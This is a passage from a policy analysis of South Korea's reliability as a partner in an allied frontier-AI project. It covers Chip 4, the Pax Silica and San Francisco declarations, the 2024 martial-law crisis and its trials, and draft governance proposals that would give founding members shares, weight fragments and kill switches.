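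South Korea's total chip exports also began to fall in August 2022, and they started growing again in November 2023, just as the 15-month decline in exports to China ended. Hu reports that total chip exports grew 12.9 percent that November and that July 2024 was their ninth consecutive month of growth. If Beijing had been punishing Korea, exports to China should have taken longer to recover, or at least fallen further, than exports elsewhere.

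Micron's results are also hard to reconcile with a boycott, since Chinese companies that avoided Korean memory would have needed to buy more from other suppliers. Micron's revenue fell by more than half from a year earlier in the quarter that ended in early March 2023, before China banned some of the company's products.

A proper estimate of the cost would subtract the percentage fall in exports to other countries from the percentage fall in exports to China, a comparison Hu does not make. If exports to China fell 35 percent and exports elsewhere fell 30 percent, for example, politics could explain at most about five percentage points of the fall, and less if American controls on Chinese chip plants or weak demand for phones caused some of the difference.

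There is no good evidence that attending Chip 4 reduced Korea's chip exports. Beijing may have retaliated in smaller ways that would not appear in trade figures, such as slowing permits for Korean companies. The episode is also a poor guide to how Beijing would react to full membership of a joint AI project, because two video meetings gave it little to retaliate against.

### What the Pax Silica Declaration commits members to

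The United States launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, where it signed the founding declaration with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign that day, according to The Korea Times' *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race*. Taiwan was a guest.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers much more than Chip 4 did, from minerals and energy to data centres and "frontier foundation models". It is not legally binding and leaves nearly every practical decision to each government.

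| Subject | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access to technology | "we will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" | Which technology, and who counts as trusted |
| Protection of technology | "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" | Whether a member must adopt any new control |
| Unfair trade | "complementary actions as appropriate" | Which actions, and who decides when they are appropriate |
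| Dependence on suppliers | "reducing excessive dependencies" | On which countries, how far and by when |

Korea agreed that cooperation in enforcing members' "respective" policies is important, but it did not agree to copy American policy. If Korea has no HBM control, the declaration does not require it to adopt one.

The declaration does not mention China or export controls, and it does not commit members to supply one another first in a shortage. It also does not set up a budget, a secretariat or a way to settle disputes. The reference to frontier models comes closest to joint AI development, but members only "encourage" efforts to work together on them. Korea could therefore remain in Pax Silica without sharing any accelerators.

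Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, described it in stronger terms. According to Asia Times, he told Politico that it "commits us to a process" of cooperation on aligning export controls and screening foreign investment. He also spoke openly of competing with China and keeping it from buying ports and other transport links. The text barely supports this description. Its vagueness made it easier for Korea to sign, but could cause a dispute if Washington asks for controls that Seoul thinks it never promised.

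The United States has not accepted much of the restraint it expects from its partners. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by CEPA, an American think tank, criticized it for deciding to let Nvidia sell H200 accelerators to China for a 25 percent fee while asking partners to coordinate their export controls.

American officials have also treated access to technology as something they can withdraw. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department made the AI company Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were two of the most advanced American models. The order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica members, so Koreans lost access too. A State Department representative said that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American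 dominance and with the coalition's purpose. Washington may have had good security reasons, but it issued the order six months after Korea signed a declaration offering trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology.

### The June 2026 summit and Korea's aims

Pax Silica had 24 members by its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. New members included India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and several European countries. The European Union also signed (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity (Kertai, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026).

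A larger membership makes it harder for Beijing to single out one country for signing. It also makes a signature less informative, because governments with very different relations with China can all accept the text. Singapore and Kazakhstan, for example, belong to both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promotes.

Helberg told the Indian news agency IANS that the partnership was "very flexible" and "a two-way street", according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). He listed a $50 million aid package for an AI logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines. None of these projects concerns memory chips. CEPA notes that Singapore and Israel have no significant chokepoint in the AI supply chain. Korea does, but Pax Silica has not yet asked it to do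 anything with its HBM.

Korea's stated aims have been mostly commercial. At the first summit, Second Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina said Korea would help stabilise supply chains through its companies' strengths in chips, batteries and energy. *Deputy foreign minister attends Pax Silica Summit* (Ahn, 2026) reports that she opened the session on chip supply chains in June and called on members to create "a stable and predictable business environment". She also presented Korea's strategy for its own chip industry and its AI Action Plan.

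Kim Jina may have aimed her request for predictability at Washington as much as at Beijing, given the annual licences and the unsettled American tariffs. In the published accounts of the two summits, she did not mention keeping memory or know-how from China. Korea seems to want Pax Silica to give its companies secure markets and a say in American policy.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, a smaller group of ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were South Korea, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The European Union and the Netherlands did not sign.

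The ten governments agreed on common definitions of the technology and infrastructure that need protection. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), sensitive technologies include knowledge and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. Samsung's and SK Hynix's methods for making HBM would fit that definition. The shared definition could help prosecutors in different countries cooperate when an engineer takes such methods to a Chinese company.

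The declaration also provides for five working groups, including one on supply-chain security. It creates no trade bans, tariffs or treaty-like obligations, and members will decide on measures later. Korea has therefore agreed on what to protect but still has not said how it will do so.

Beijing has responded critically. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and politicising the AI supply chain. There are no reports that China has punished Korea for signing either declaration, though only three weeks have passed since the second.

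### Why signing was easier in 2025

Korea's position had changed in several ways between the two decisions.

| | Chip 4, August 2022 | Pax Silica, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's decision | To attend a preliminary meeting | To sign a non-binding declaration |
| Other governments | United States, Japan, Taiwan | Six other signatories, with Taiwan as a guest |
| Subject | Chips | The whole AI supply chain |
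| China's share of Korean chip exports that year | 53.1% | 40.3% |
| Memory market | Stocks rising, demand weakening | Demand and prices rising |
| American pressure | Subsidy conditions and planned controls | Tariffs and expiring permissions for plants in China |

Chinese pressure had become a reason to join as well as to stay out. China's rare-earth rules and Hanwha Ocean sanctions of October 2025 had shown Korean companies that Beijing could act against them even though Seoul had joined no formal chip alliance. A group working on mineral supplies offered them something Chip 4 did not.

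Taiwan took part as a guest and did not sign, which also removed an obstacle by letting Seoul join without entering a formal agreement with Taipei. Pax Silica's wider scope helped too, because Korean diplomats could present it as cooperation on energy and minerals rather than an alliance against China's chip industry.

The growth of HBM had made American customers much more important to SK Hynix, and rising demand made a Chinese boycott less dangerous than it would have been in 2022.

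Washington had also become a more immediate threat to Korean companies. Seoul had just pledged $350 billion in investment to get lower tariffs, and the Korean plants' VEU status was due to expire 19 days after the summit. There is no evidence that Washington made the annual licences that replaced that status conditional on Korea's signature. Still, December 2025 would have been a bad time to refuse an American invitation that required so little of Seoul.

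Asia Times similarly describes Japan's and Korea's signatures as a way to please the Trump administration while getting on with their own chip projects. Two days before the summit, President Lee Jae Myung had chaired a meeting on a plan for ten new Korean chip factories. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, offers another motive. It argues that the initiative separates allies, who help build the technology, from clients, who can only buy it. Korea, which already makes most of the world's HBM, would not want Washington to treat it as a client.

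### Alignment or a cheap signature

These events may mean that South Korea has chosen the American side. It signed Pax Silica at the start, under a president whose party had usually been more cautious than Yoon's about confronting China, and in November 2026 it joined the smaller group that wants stronger protection for technology. But it may also have signed because the text required almost nothing.

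An act is good evidence of reliability only if an unreliable government would have been less likely to do it. Suppose a coalition thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Korea is reliable, meaning that it would keep cooperating under serious Chinese pressure. If a reliable Korea had a 95 percent chance of signing the Pax Silica declaration and an unreliable one had an 80 percent chance, its signature should raise the coalition's estimate to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent. An act requiring more sacrifice, with probabilities of 60 and 15 percent, would raise the estimate to 80 percent. These probabilities are illustrative, but it is hard to see why even an unreliable Korea would have refused to sign in December 2025.

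By this standard, Korea's decision to attend Chip 4 may have been stronger evidence than its signing of Pax Silica three years later, although it promised less. Yoon's government agreed to attend after Beijing had publicly objected, when the memory market was weakening and more than half of Korea's chip exports went to China. It limited the risk by committing to only one meeting. The decision is also better evidence about Yoon than about later presidents.

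The San Francisco Declaration is somewhat better evidence of alignment than the original declaration, because most Pax Silica members did not sign it. But Korea has not yet lost anything by signing it either. Seoul could show stronger alignment by adopting its own HBM control, or by promising that Korean companies would not take over sales that China denies to Micron. Neither step is known to have followed from Pax Silica, and Samsung and SK Hynix are still upgrading their plants in China.

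The second reading better explains the signature of December 2025, but Korea's participation since then suggests that it is moving slowly towards the first. The new working groups could be a harder test if they ask members for specific measures, such as common rules on passing chipmaking knowledge to Chinese companies. Korea would then have to decide whether to change its laws and risk Chinese retaliation.

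## The martial-law crisis and the continuity of Korean policy

Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so any commitment South Korea makes to a coalition has to outlast the president who makes it. President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to govern by martial law in December 2024 gave people who doubt Korea's reliability a reason to call the country politically volatile. Political volatility can mean a breakdown of the constitutional rules that decide who governs, a change of leader under those rules, or a shift in alignment from one foreign power towards another. Within six months, South Korea came close to a constitutional breakdown and changed its leader, but its alignment moved very little.

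### From martial law to a new president

Yoon declared martial law at 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. Soldiers landed at parliament by helicopter and broke windows to get in, while police closed the gates and some lawmakers climbed over the walls, according to the Constitutional Court's ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members demands it. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got in voted unanimously to end it, and the cabinet complied at about 4.30.

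Impeachment takes 200 votes. The first attempt failed on 7 December because Yoon's People Power Party boycotted it and only 195 members took part. A week later parliament impeached him by 204 votes to 85, with help from twelve members of his own party, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Korean President Impeached*. By then 75 percent of South Koreans supported impeachment and 11 percent approved of Yoon, according to a Gallup Korea poll reported by The Korea Times (2024).

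Three acting presidents followed. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo took over on 14 December, but parliament impeached him too after he refused to fill vacancies on the Constitutional Court. Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok replaced him on 27 December. Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025) reports that the court dismissed the case against Han on 24 March 2025. He returned as acting president, then resigned in early May to run for president. Choi resigned as well, which left the education minister, Lee Ju-ho, in charge.

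The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office by eight votes to none on 4 April. Lee Jae Myung, the leader of the opposition Democratic Party, won the election on 3 June and became president the next day. His term runs until 2030.

### The trials

Prosecutors have charged Yoon in several separate cases.

| Charge | Latest ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison, February 2026 | Appeal ruling due 26 January 2027 |
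| Sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law | 23 years, reduced from 30, December 2026 | Decided on first appeal |
| Bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years, July 2026 | Final |
| False statements in the 2022 election campaign | 18 months, suspended, November 2026 | Yoon's lawyers plan a further appeal |
| Perjury at Han's trial | Acquittal, November 2026 | Final |

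In the insurrection case, the lower court found that Yoon had sent troops to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). Yoon Min-sik's *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made* (2026) reports that the former president told the appeal court he had acted within his constitutional rights and meant to alert the public to a crisis. The prosecution wants the death penalty, although South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997.

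The election case could also hurt the People Power Party, which has usually been the more pro-American of the two main parties. If the conviction becomes final, the party will have to repay 39.7 billion won (about $30 million) in campaign funds (Jung, 2026, *Yoon loses appeal in election law case*).

The courts have ruled in the defendants' favour on some points. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned Han's 15-year sentence and ordered a retrial. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026), the judges did not find him guilty for suggesting a cabinet meeting before the declaration, but ruled that he took part in the insurrection after it by pressing ministers to sign the decree. A week later the court upheld Yoon's acquittal on a perjury charge.

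### How close Yoon came to succeeding

In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, Hong, a Korean judge, writes that the removal ruling demonstrates "the resilience of a healthy constitutional democracy". A good deal of evidence supports this view. Parliament ended martial law within hours, judges of different political backgrounds agreed on the verdict, and the country held an orderly election two months later.

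The Constitutional Court said parliament could vote so quickly only because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Yoon had told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough lawmakers arrived. The vote needed 151 members, so keeping out 40 of the 190 who voted would have prevented it.

Yoon's removal was also less certain than the unanimous ruling suggests. The Constitutional Court should have nine justices but had six when it received the case. Removing a president takes six votes, so a single dissent at that point would have put Yoon back in office. Choi appointed two more justices on 31 December, although some cabinet colleagues objected. Two others were due to retire on 18 April, and the court ruled two weeks before that date, which Hong notes was the deadline for keeping its quorum.

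The drone flights into North Korea probably endangered the memory supply more than martial law did. The appeal court found that Yoon approved the flights to provoke the North into an attack and called this "highly reprehensible", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). If the North had responded with force, the fighting might have spread to the area where Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM. Parliament could vote against martial law because Yoon had announced it on television, but it had no such chance to stop the drone flights because they were secret.

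Korean institutions were therefore much better at ending Yoon's abuse of power than at preventing it. One attempt in the 37 years between the start of the present constitution and 2024 gives a crude rate of 2.7 percent a year, or about a 24 percent chance over a ten-year AI project. A single event is a poor basis for a forecast, and Yoon's life sentence should deter his successors. But a president who tried again would have learned from his mistakes, such as sending in troops too late to stop the vote.

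### Chip exports, controls and legislation during the crisis

The crisis had no visible effect on chip exports. The table uses the Korean trade ministry's monthly figures.

| Month | Who held the president's powers | Chip exports | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Yoon, then Han, then Choi | $14.5 billion | +31.5% |
| January 2025 | Choi | $10.1 billion | +8.1% |
| February 2025 | Choi | $9.6 billion | −3.0% |
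| March 2025 | Choi, then Han | $13.1 billion | +11.9% |
| April 2025 | Han | $11.7 billion | +17.2% |
| May 2025 | Han, then Lee Ju-ho | $13.8 billion | +21.2% |

Chip exports over the six months totaled $72.8 billion, about 15 percent more than a year earlier. The small fall in February is consistent with that winter's weak memory prices. Chip exports also rose in 2017, by more than half, the year the Constitutional Court removed President Park Geun-hye. The rest of the economy did worse in 2025. The won fell to its lowest level since 2009, and output shrank slightly in the first quarter.

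These figures show that the fabs can run for several months without a working government, but not what would happen under lasting military rule. Yoon's decree banned strikes, and by the next morning the main trade union federation had called an indefinite general strike. If the army had stayed in the streets, the strike might have tested how long automated fabs can run with few workers.

American controls on Korean HBM also stayed in force, but this is weak evidence of continuity in Korean policy, since they bind Samsung whoever governs in Seoul. BIS happened to announce its HBM rule the day before martial law, so Samsung's last rush of legal sales to China took place while South Korea was going through three heads of state. The crisis probably did not cause the rush, but if Washington had wanted Seoul to stop the sales, it would have struggled to find anyone with the authority to do so.

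Washington continued to treat the two companies as partners during the crisis. On 19 and 20 December, less than a week after parliament impeached Yoon, the US Commerce Department finalised subsidies of up to $458 million for SK Hynix and $4.7 billion for Samsung.

Chip legislation also continued. In February 2025, with Choi as acting president, the two main parties together raised the tax credit for large chipmakers' investments from 15 to 20 percent. Parliament did not pass a broader chip support act until January 2026, mainly because the parties disagreed over whether to exempt chip researchers from the 52-hour limit on the working week. The People Power Party wanted the exemption, but the Democratic Party opposed it, and the act passed without it. That dispute had begun before martial law and would have slowed the act anyway. Both parties want to support Samsung and SK Hynix and disagree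 mostly about labour law.

### The passage on foreign policy in the first impeachment motion

The best evidence that a change of leader might change Korea's alignment is the opposition's first impeachment motion against Yoon. Besides accusing him of breaking the constitution, six parties wrote that he had "ignored geopolitical balance", provoked North Korea, China and Russia, and followed an "unusual pro-Japan stance". The Korea Times' *Impeachment bid fuels US-China tensions over S. Korean leader's policies* (2024) gives the text and describes the reactions. American officials asked why the opposition was treating better relations with Japan as grounds for impeachment, and the US ambassador cancelled a meeting with Lee Jae Myung. The opposition dropped the passage from its second motion, saying it had written the first in a hurry. Chinese representatives then asked privately whether Washington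 had pressed for the deletion.

The passage shows that part of the opposition disliked Yoon's closeness to Washington and Tokyo enough to object to it in a constitutional document, but its deletion shows that party leaders did not think the objection was worth a quarrel with the United States. They may also have deleted it simply to win votes, since the opposition held 192 seats and needed at least eight votes from Yoon's party, whose members were unlikely to condemn a foreign policy they supported. The passage did not mention chips or export controls, and none of the five grounds on which the Constitutional Court removed Yoon concerned foreign policy.

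Officials continued existing policy during the political crisis. On the day parliament impeached Yoon, the foreign minister told the American ambassador that Seoul's policy would remain centred on the alliance, according to The Edge Singapore. The Washington Times (2024) reported that diplomats also briefed the Chinese and Japanese ambassadors. But officials could only continue what earlier presidents had agreed. Kim (2026) writes in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that the crisis paralysed high-level diplomacy until Lee's election. For five months of that time, Donald Trump was setting his new trade policy, and no Korean leader had the standing to negotiate a major deal with him.

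### Lee's dealings with Tokyo, Washington and Beijing

Lee's earlier remarks gave Washington some reason to worry. In March 2024 he mocked Yoon for provoking China and said Korea should simply say "thank you" to both China and Taiwan. As president, he has mostly continued Yoon's policy towards Japan and the United States. In August 2025 he visited Tokyo before Washington, becoming the first Korean president to choose Japan for a first bilateral trip abroad since Korea and Japan established relations in 1965. Two days later he told an audience in Washington that Korea could no longer follow the approach many Koreans had long recommended of relying on the United States for security and on China for its economy.

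Lee's actions are better evidence of his policy than his speeches. He made the $350 billion investment deal with Trump, and his government signed Pax Silica. In September 2026 Trump announced that about $200 billion of Korean money would go into American energy projects, including $54 billion for a gas pipeline in Alaska, according to Law360's *Trump Says S. Korea Investing $54B In Alaska Gas Pipeline*. The amount matches the cash part of the 2025 deal, so it is probably not new money, but it suggests Seoul is carrying out an unpopular and expensive promise.

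Lee has also repaired relations with Beijing. Xi Jinping came to South Korea on 30 October 2025 for a regional summit, his first visit in eleven years, and met Lee on 1 November. Lee went to Beijing in January 2026 with about 200 business leaders, including the heads of Samsung and SK. Xi urged Lee to stand on the right side of history. When China and Japan quarrelled over Taiwan in late 2025, Lee declined to take sides. There are no reports that he offered Beijing anything on HBM or chipmaking tools. A coalition partner should expect Seoul to cooperate on technology but stay out of disputes over Taiwan.

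Lee differs more clearly from Yoon on North Korea because he wants talks with Pyongyang. Matsuo (2026), in *South Korea's Russia Policy Starts With North Korea*, attributes even the recent tension between Seoul and Ukraine to Lee's pursuit of talks and sees no broader shift in policy. His approach could still matter to an AI project. If Pyongyang or Beijing offered progress on the peninsula in return for South Korean restraint elsewhere, Lee would have more reason than Yoon to consider the offer.

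The presidency has passed between conservatives and liberals five times since 1998, and no new government has left the American alliance. The liberal Roh Moo-hyun sent troops to Iraq and negotiated a free-trade agreement with Washington. The next liberal president, Moon Jae-in, kept the THAAD missile-defence battery that Beijing wanted him to remove. But in October 2017, less than six months after taking office, Moon also gave Beijing assurances about future cooperation with the United States. A new Korean president is thus unlikely to leave the alliance but may well limit further cooperation. A ten-year project that began in 2027 would have to deal with at least two more presidents, after the elections due in 2030 and 2035.

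### Public opinion on China and the alliance

Korean voters would make a turn towards China difficult. In a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2025, as the crisis was ending, 89 percent of South Koreans named the United States as their country's most important ally, and a large majority viewed China unfavourably. Dislike of China is strongest on the right. Yoon tried to exploit it in a December 2024 speech that mentioned Chinese nationals suspected of spying, and some of his supporters spread rumours of Chinese interference in Korean elections.

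Opinion of the United States is less stable than support for the alliance. According to Pew, the share of South Koreans with a favourable view of the United States fell from 77 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025, after Trump returned to office. Surveys like these do not measure what people would give up. A voter can dislike China and still oppose a joint AI project if Samsung might lose its plant in Xi'an as a result. Public opinion would probably stop a Korean president from leaving a coalition to please Beijing, but it might not stop one from quietly delaying a measure Beijing opposed.

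### The sensitive-country listing

In January 2025, during the crisis, the US Department of Energy added South Korea to its list of "sensitive" countries. Researchers from these countries need an extra security review before they can visit the department's laboratories or work with them. The department put Korea in the lowest category and said the listing created no new restrictions on scientific cooperation. Seoul learned of the listing only in March, through unofficial channels, which suggests that communication between the two governments had suffered. The listing took effect on 15 April.

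The timing made many Koreans suspect a link with martial law. Others blamed talk of a Korean nuclear bomb. Yoon had raised the possibility in 2023, and 76 percent of South Koreans supported a bomb in a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank. But Joseph Yun, the acting American ambassador, said some Korean visitors had mishandled sensitive information at the laboratories, and Seoul's foreign ministry said the problem was security there, not foreign policy. In one earlier case, a laboratory contractor tried to board a flight to South Korea with export-controlled reactor software.

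The official explanation is plausible, since thousands of Koreans visit the laboratories each year, but the department has not published the evidence behind its decision. Being on the list does not mean Washington regards a country as hostile. Israel, India and Taiwan have also been on it, and South Korea was on it from 1981 to 1994. In August 2026 the local news site Busan Haps reported that Seoul was still trying to get off the list, and there are no reports that it has succeeded.

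For an AI project, the stated reason for the listing, careless handling of secrets, is more worrying than the suspected political ones because it can continue under any government, while a president who talks about nuclear weapons leaves office after five years. The listing could also delay joint research, because the Energy Department runs some of the most powerful American supercomputers and would be a natural host.

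### The change of president in Washington

American policy towards Korean chipmakers changed much more after Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025 than Korean policy did after Lee replaced Yoon. Within a year, Washington had ended the open-ended authorisation for the Korean plants in China, imposed new tariffs on Korean goods and reopened the terms of some of Biden's chip subsidies. It also considered demanding shares in companies such as Samsung in return for the subsidies. In September 2025 immigration officers detained more than 300 Korean workers at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia, although Trump was asking Korean companies to build more factories in the United States. Lee made no comparable change to the rules that American chip companies face in Korea.

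American unreliability does not excuse Korea's own weaknesses. A joint project needs every important member to keep its promises, so the risk that Seoul changes policy adds to the risk that Washington does. But if Korean leaders expect the next American president to rewrite the terms, they have good reason to keep Korean plants in China running and to avoid promises that would be hard to take back.

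## Terms on which South Korea could belong to an allied AI project

Pax Silica requires little of South Korea, but the members of a joint project to build frontier AI would have to agree on how Korea votes, what it may see and how it can leave. Researchers have drafted rules for such projects. Two of the drafts include South Korea because of its chip industry, but neither covers Korean companies' plants in China.

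### Published proposals

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, proposes the satellite organisation Intelsat as a precedent for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 percent on top of the US share. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States also needed some European votes for these decisions.

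The 2025 report does not settle who would belong to an AGI project, but it suggests "a small number of founding members who have full technological access" and a larger group with "more limited access". It names TSMC and ASML as suppliers that the United States cannot currently replace, but does not mention the Korean memory makers. It also notes that sharing secrets would be easier if only the Five Eyes belonged. That intelligence alliance consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so Korea would be left out.

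Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that would make South Korea a founding member. It would join the Five Eyes as one of the "Essential semiconductor supply chain countries (excluding Taiwan)", along with the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. The paper explains that these supply chain countries have "hard power when it comes to AI development".

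The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the eight other founders would share 15 percent. If they split it equally, Korea would get 1.9 percent, enough for a seat on the board. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that follow the project's rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. A simple majority would settle most questions, so Washington could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need "a two-thirds majority and agreement from at least ⅔ of Founding Members", so Washington would have to win over five of the other eight founders.

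Korea's influence would depend almost entirely on that second condition. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with 52 of 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent, which is a two-thirds majority. The draft treaty omits the second condition and says only "Major decisions are made by supermajority (⅔) vote share." Under that wording, Korea's vote could not affect major decisions until other members had bought shares.

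Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it more likely that China will join later. Members could buy frontier chips, so China's membership would end the denial of HBM that makes Korean cooperation valuable to many supporters of a coalition. Forethought calls the proposal work in progress and describes its core idea as giving other countries "meaningful influence over only a relatively small number of decisions".

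Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, leading AI companies and allied democracies, including "Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in East Asia". He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which three tiers of partner countries received different amounts of technology and work according to what they paid. He thinks allies are unlikely to get formal votes, but Washington would notify and consult them, and they "could always withdraw participation".

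Belfield describes two ways of sharing the finished model. Members could use it over a network without holding a copy, which better protects it from theft. Alternatively, licensed organisations in each country could receive the weights, which would give members faster service and more independence. He would keep the computing clusters in the United States, under American security.

### The case for admitting South Korea

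The argument for membership starts with the project's need for HBM. Belfield estimates that a training run around 2030 could require a 5-gigawatt data centre. At Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin accelerators per 100 megawatts, the data centre would hold 2 million accelerators, which would need 16 million memory stacks. That is about a third of the stacks Nvidia needs for all the accelerators Epoch AI expects it to sell in 2026. A new project could hardly buy that many in a shortage without displacing other customers. Without Korean stacks, the allies would lose about four-fifths of new accelerator production.

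The next premise is that Korea's membership would make the chip supply safer. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers a scenario in which countries restrict chipmaking components to force the leading AI power to share its model weights. A consortium that included the whole supply chain would face fewer such threats. The 2026 proposal also lists threats to withhold chips or equipment, or to supply China instead, as reasons for Washington to accept partners.

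South Korea could hardly make such a threat credible today, because it depends on American tools, customers and military protection. Forethought replies that governments would behave differently if they expected AGI soon and feared that another country would control it. That may be true, but it is a guess, since no government has faced that situation. Membership would more reliably help with ordinary problems, such as a project that cannot get enough HBM stacks in a shortage or an engineer who takes HBM methods to China.

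The last premise is that membership binds better than a contract. A contract does have one advantage, because Samsung can owe damages under it but is not a party to a treaty between governments. But damages may not be enough in a shortage. If a buyer has agreed to pay 100 for a stack and the penalty for not delivering is 20, Samsung gains by breaking the contract once someone else offers more than 120. Prices rose by much more than that in the shortage of 2026. A Korean law requiring companies to fill the project's orders first would prevent this, and only the Korean government could pass it.

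Membership also gives Korea a reason to keep its promises, because it could lose years of profits and access to better models if it broke them. This works best if the benefits arrive gradually, since Korea would have less reason to stay if it received a full copy of the model weights at the start.

These premises make a good case for a binding agreement with the Korean government, but a weaker one for giving it a vote on how to build or deploy AI. The project needs Korean law to give its memory-chip orders priority, and Seoul could agree to that without becoming a full member.

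### Whether purchases and American controls are enough

Sceptics can reply that American purchases and export controls already give the allies what they need. Companies have also made large supply agreements without any joint project. In October 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix agreed to supply Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, whose demand could reach 900,000 chips a month, according to Semafor's *South Korea gets a boost in AI race with Stargate deal* (2025). But the Express Tribune (2025) quotes a Korean presidential adviser saying that OpenAI wanted 900,000 wafers in 2029. The difference is enormous because one wafer yields hundreds of memory dies, so such announcements are a poor guide to firm orders.

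A Korean control on HBM would cover two risks to the American one. Washington could trade its rule away, or its power to enforce the rule may weaken as the Korean companies try out Chinese tools. Washington is more likely to trade the rule away than to lose the power to enforce it, because replacing American equipment throughout the fabs in Korea would take many years.

Export controls can stop a sale but cannot compel a delivery. Belfield notes that the American Defense Production Act is built around making companies complete government orders first. Washington could use it on Micron's plants in Idaho and Virginia, but not on a Samsung fab in Korea. The sceptics are therefore largely right about keeping HBM from China this decade, but less convincing about priority in a shortage, especially for a new buyer competing with Nvidia's long-term contracts.

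### The case for limits

Founding members would get much more than a supplier needs. Under the 2026 proposal, half the computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Both measures are meant to stop the US government from taking over the project.

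The divided weights would protect the project fairly well from Chinese pressure on Korea. Decryption requires six of the nine founders, so a thief who stole Korea's part would still need five others. Korea also could not block decryption alone, because the other eight would be enough. The kill switches are more worrying because Forethought does not say whether one government could use them alone. If one could, Beijing could stop the whole project by pressuring only the most exposed founder. Requiring three or four governments to act together would greatly reduce this danger and still restrain Washington.

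China has several ways to apply such pressure, including the Korean plants on its territory and its record of punishing Korean companies. Critics of full membership can add that conditions would not remove these sources of pressure. Even if Seoul promised to resist Beijing, the Xi'an plant would still be in China, and a leaked secret cannot be taken back. Korean voters might not support resistance. CFR's *Strengthening Strategic Technology Cooperation Between South Korea and the United States*, the summary of a 2023 workshop, cites a poll in which 63.2 percent of Koreans said the country should not accept losses in its chip industry even if refusing harmed the American alliance.

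Leaks would be a problem with any member. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected online that it might be hard or impossible to stop a multilateral project's technology from spreading. Belfield recalls that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the wartime atomic bomb project, was a British citizen, and that several Americans also spied for Moscow. Korea's earlier chip leaks and its place on the US Energy Department's sensitive-country list justify strict vetting, but they do not show that Korean researchers would be less trustworthy than British or Japanese ones.

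Conditions on South Korea's membership cannot end its exposure to China, but they can limit what Beijing would gain from it. If Korea has no access to model weights, no kill switch and no vote on deployment, Beijing can at most use Korea to delay memory deliveries. HBM makers do not need to see the model. Samsung needs to know how fast a stack must run and how many to deliver, and Nvidia can tell it both.

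The F-35 programme supports this distinction. South Korea flies the aircraft as a customer but was never a partner in developing it. Turkey was a partner until the United States removed it in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft, and some kept delivering for years while the Pentagon found replacements. Washington could thus end Turkey's access to the programme while still using its suppliers, though an HBM maker would be far harder to replace.

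### What Korea offers besides memory

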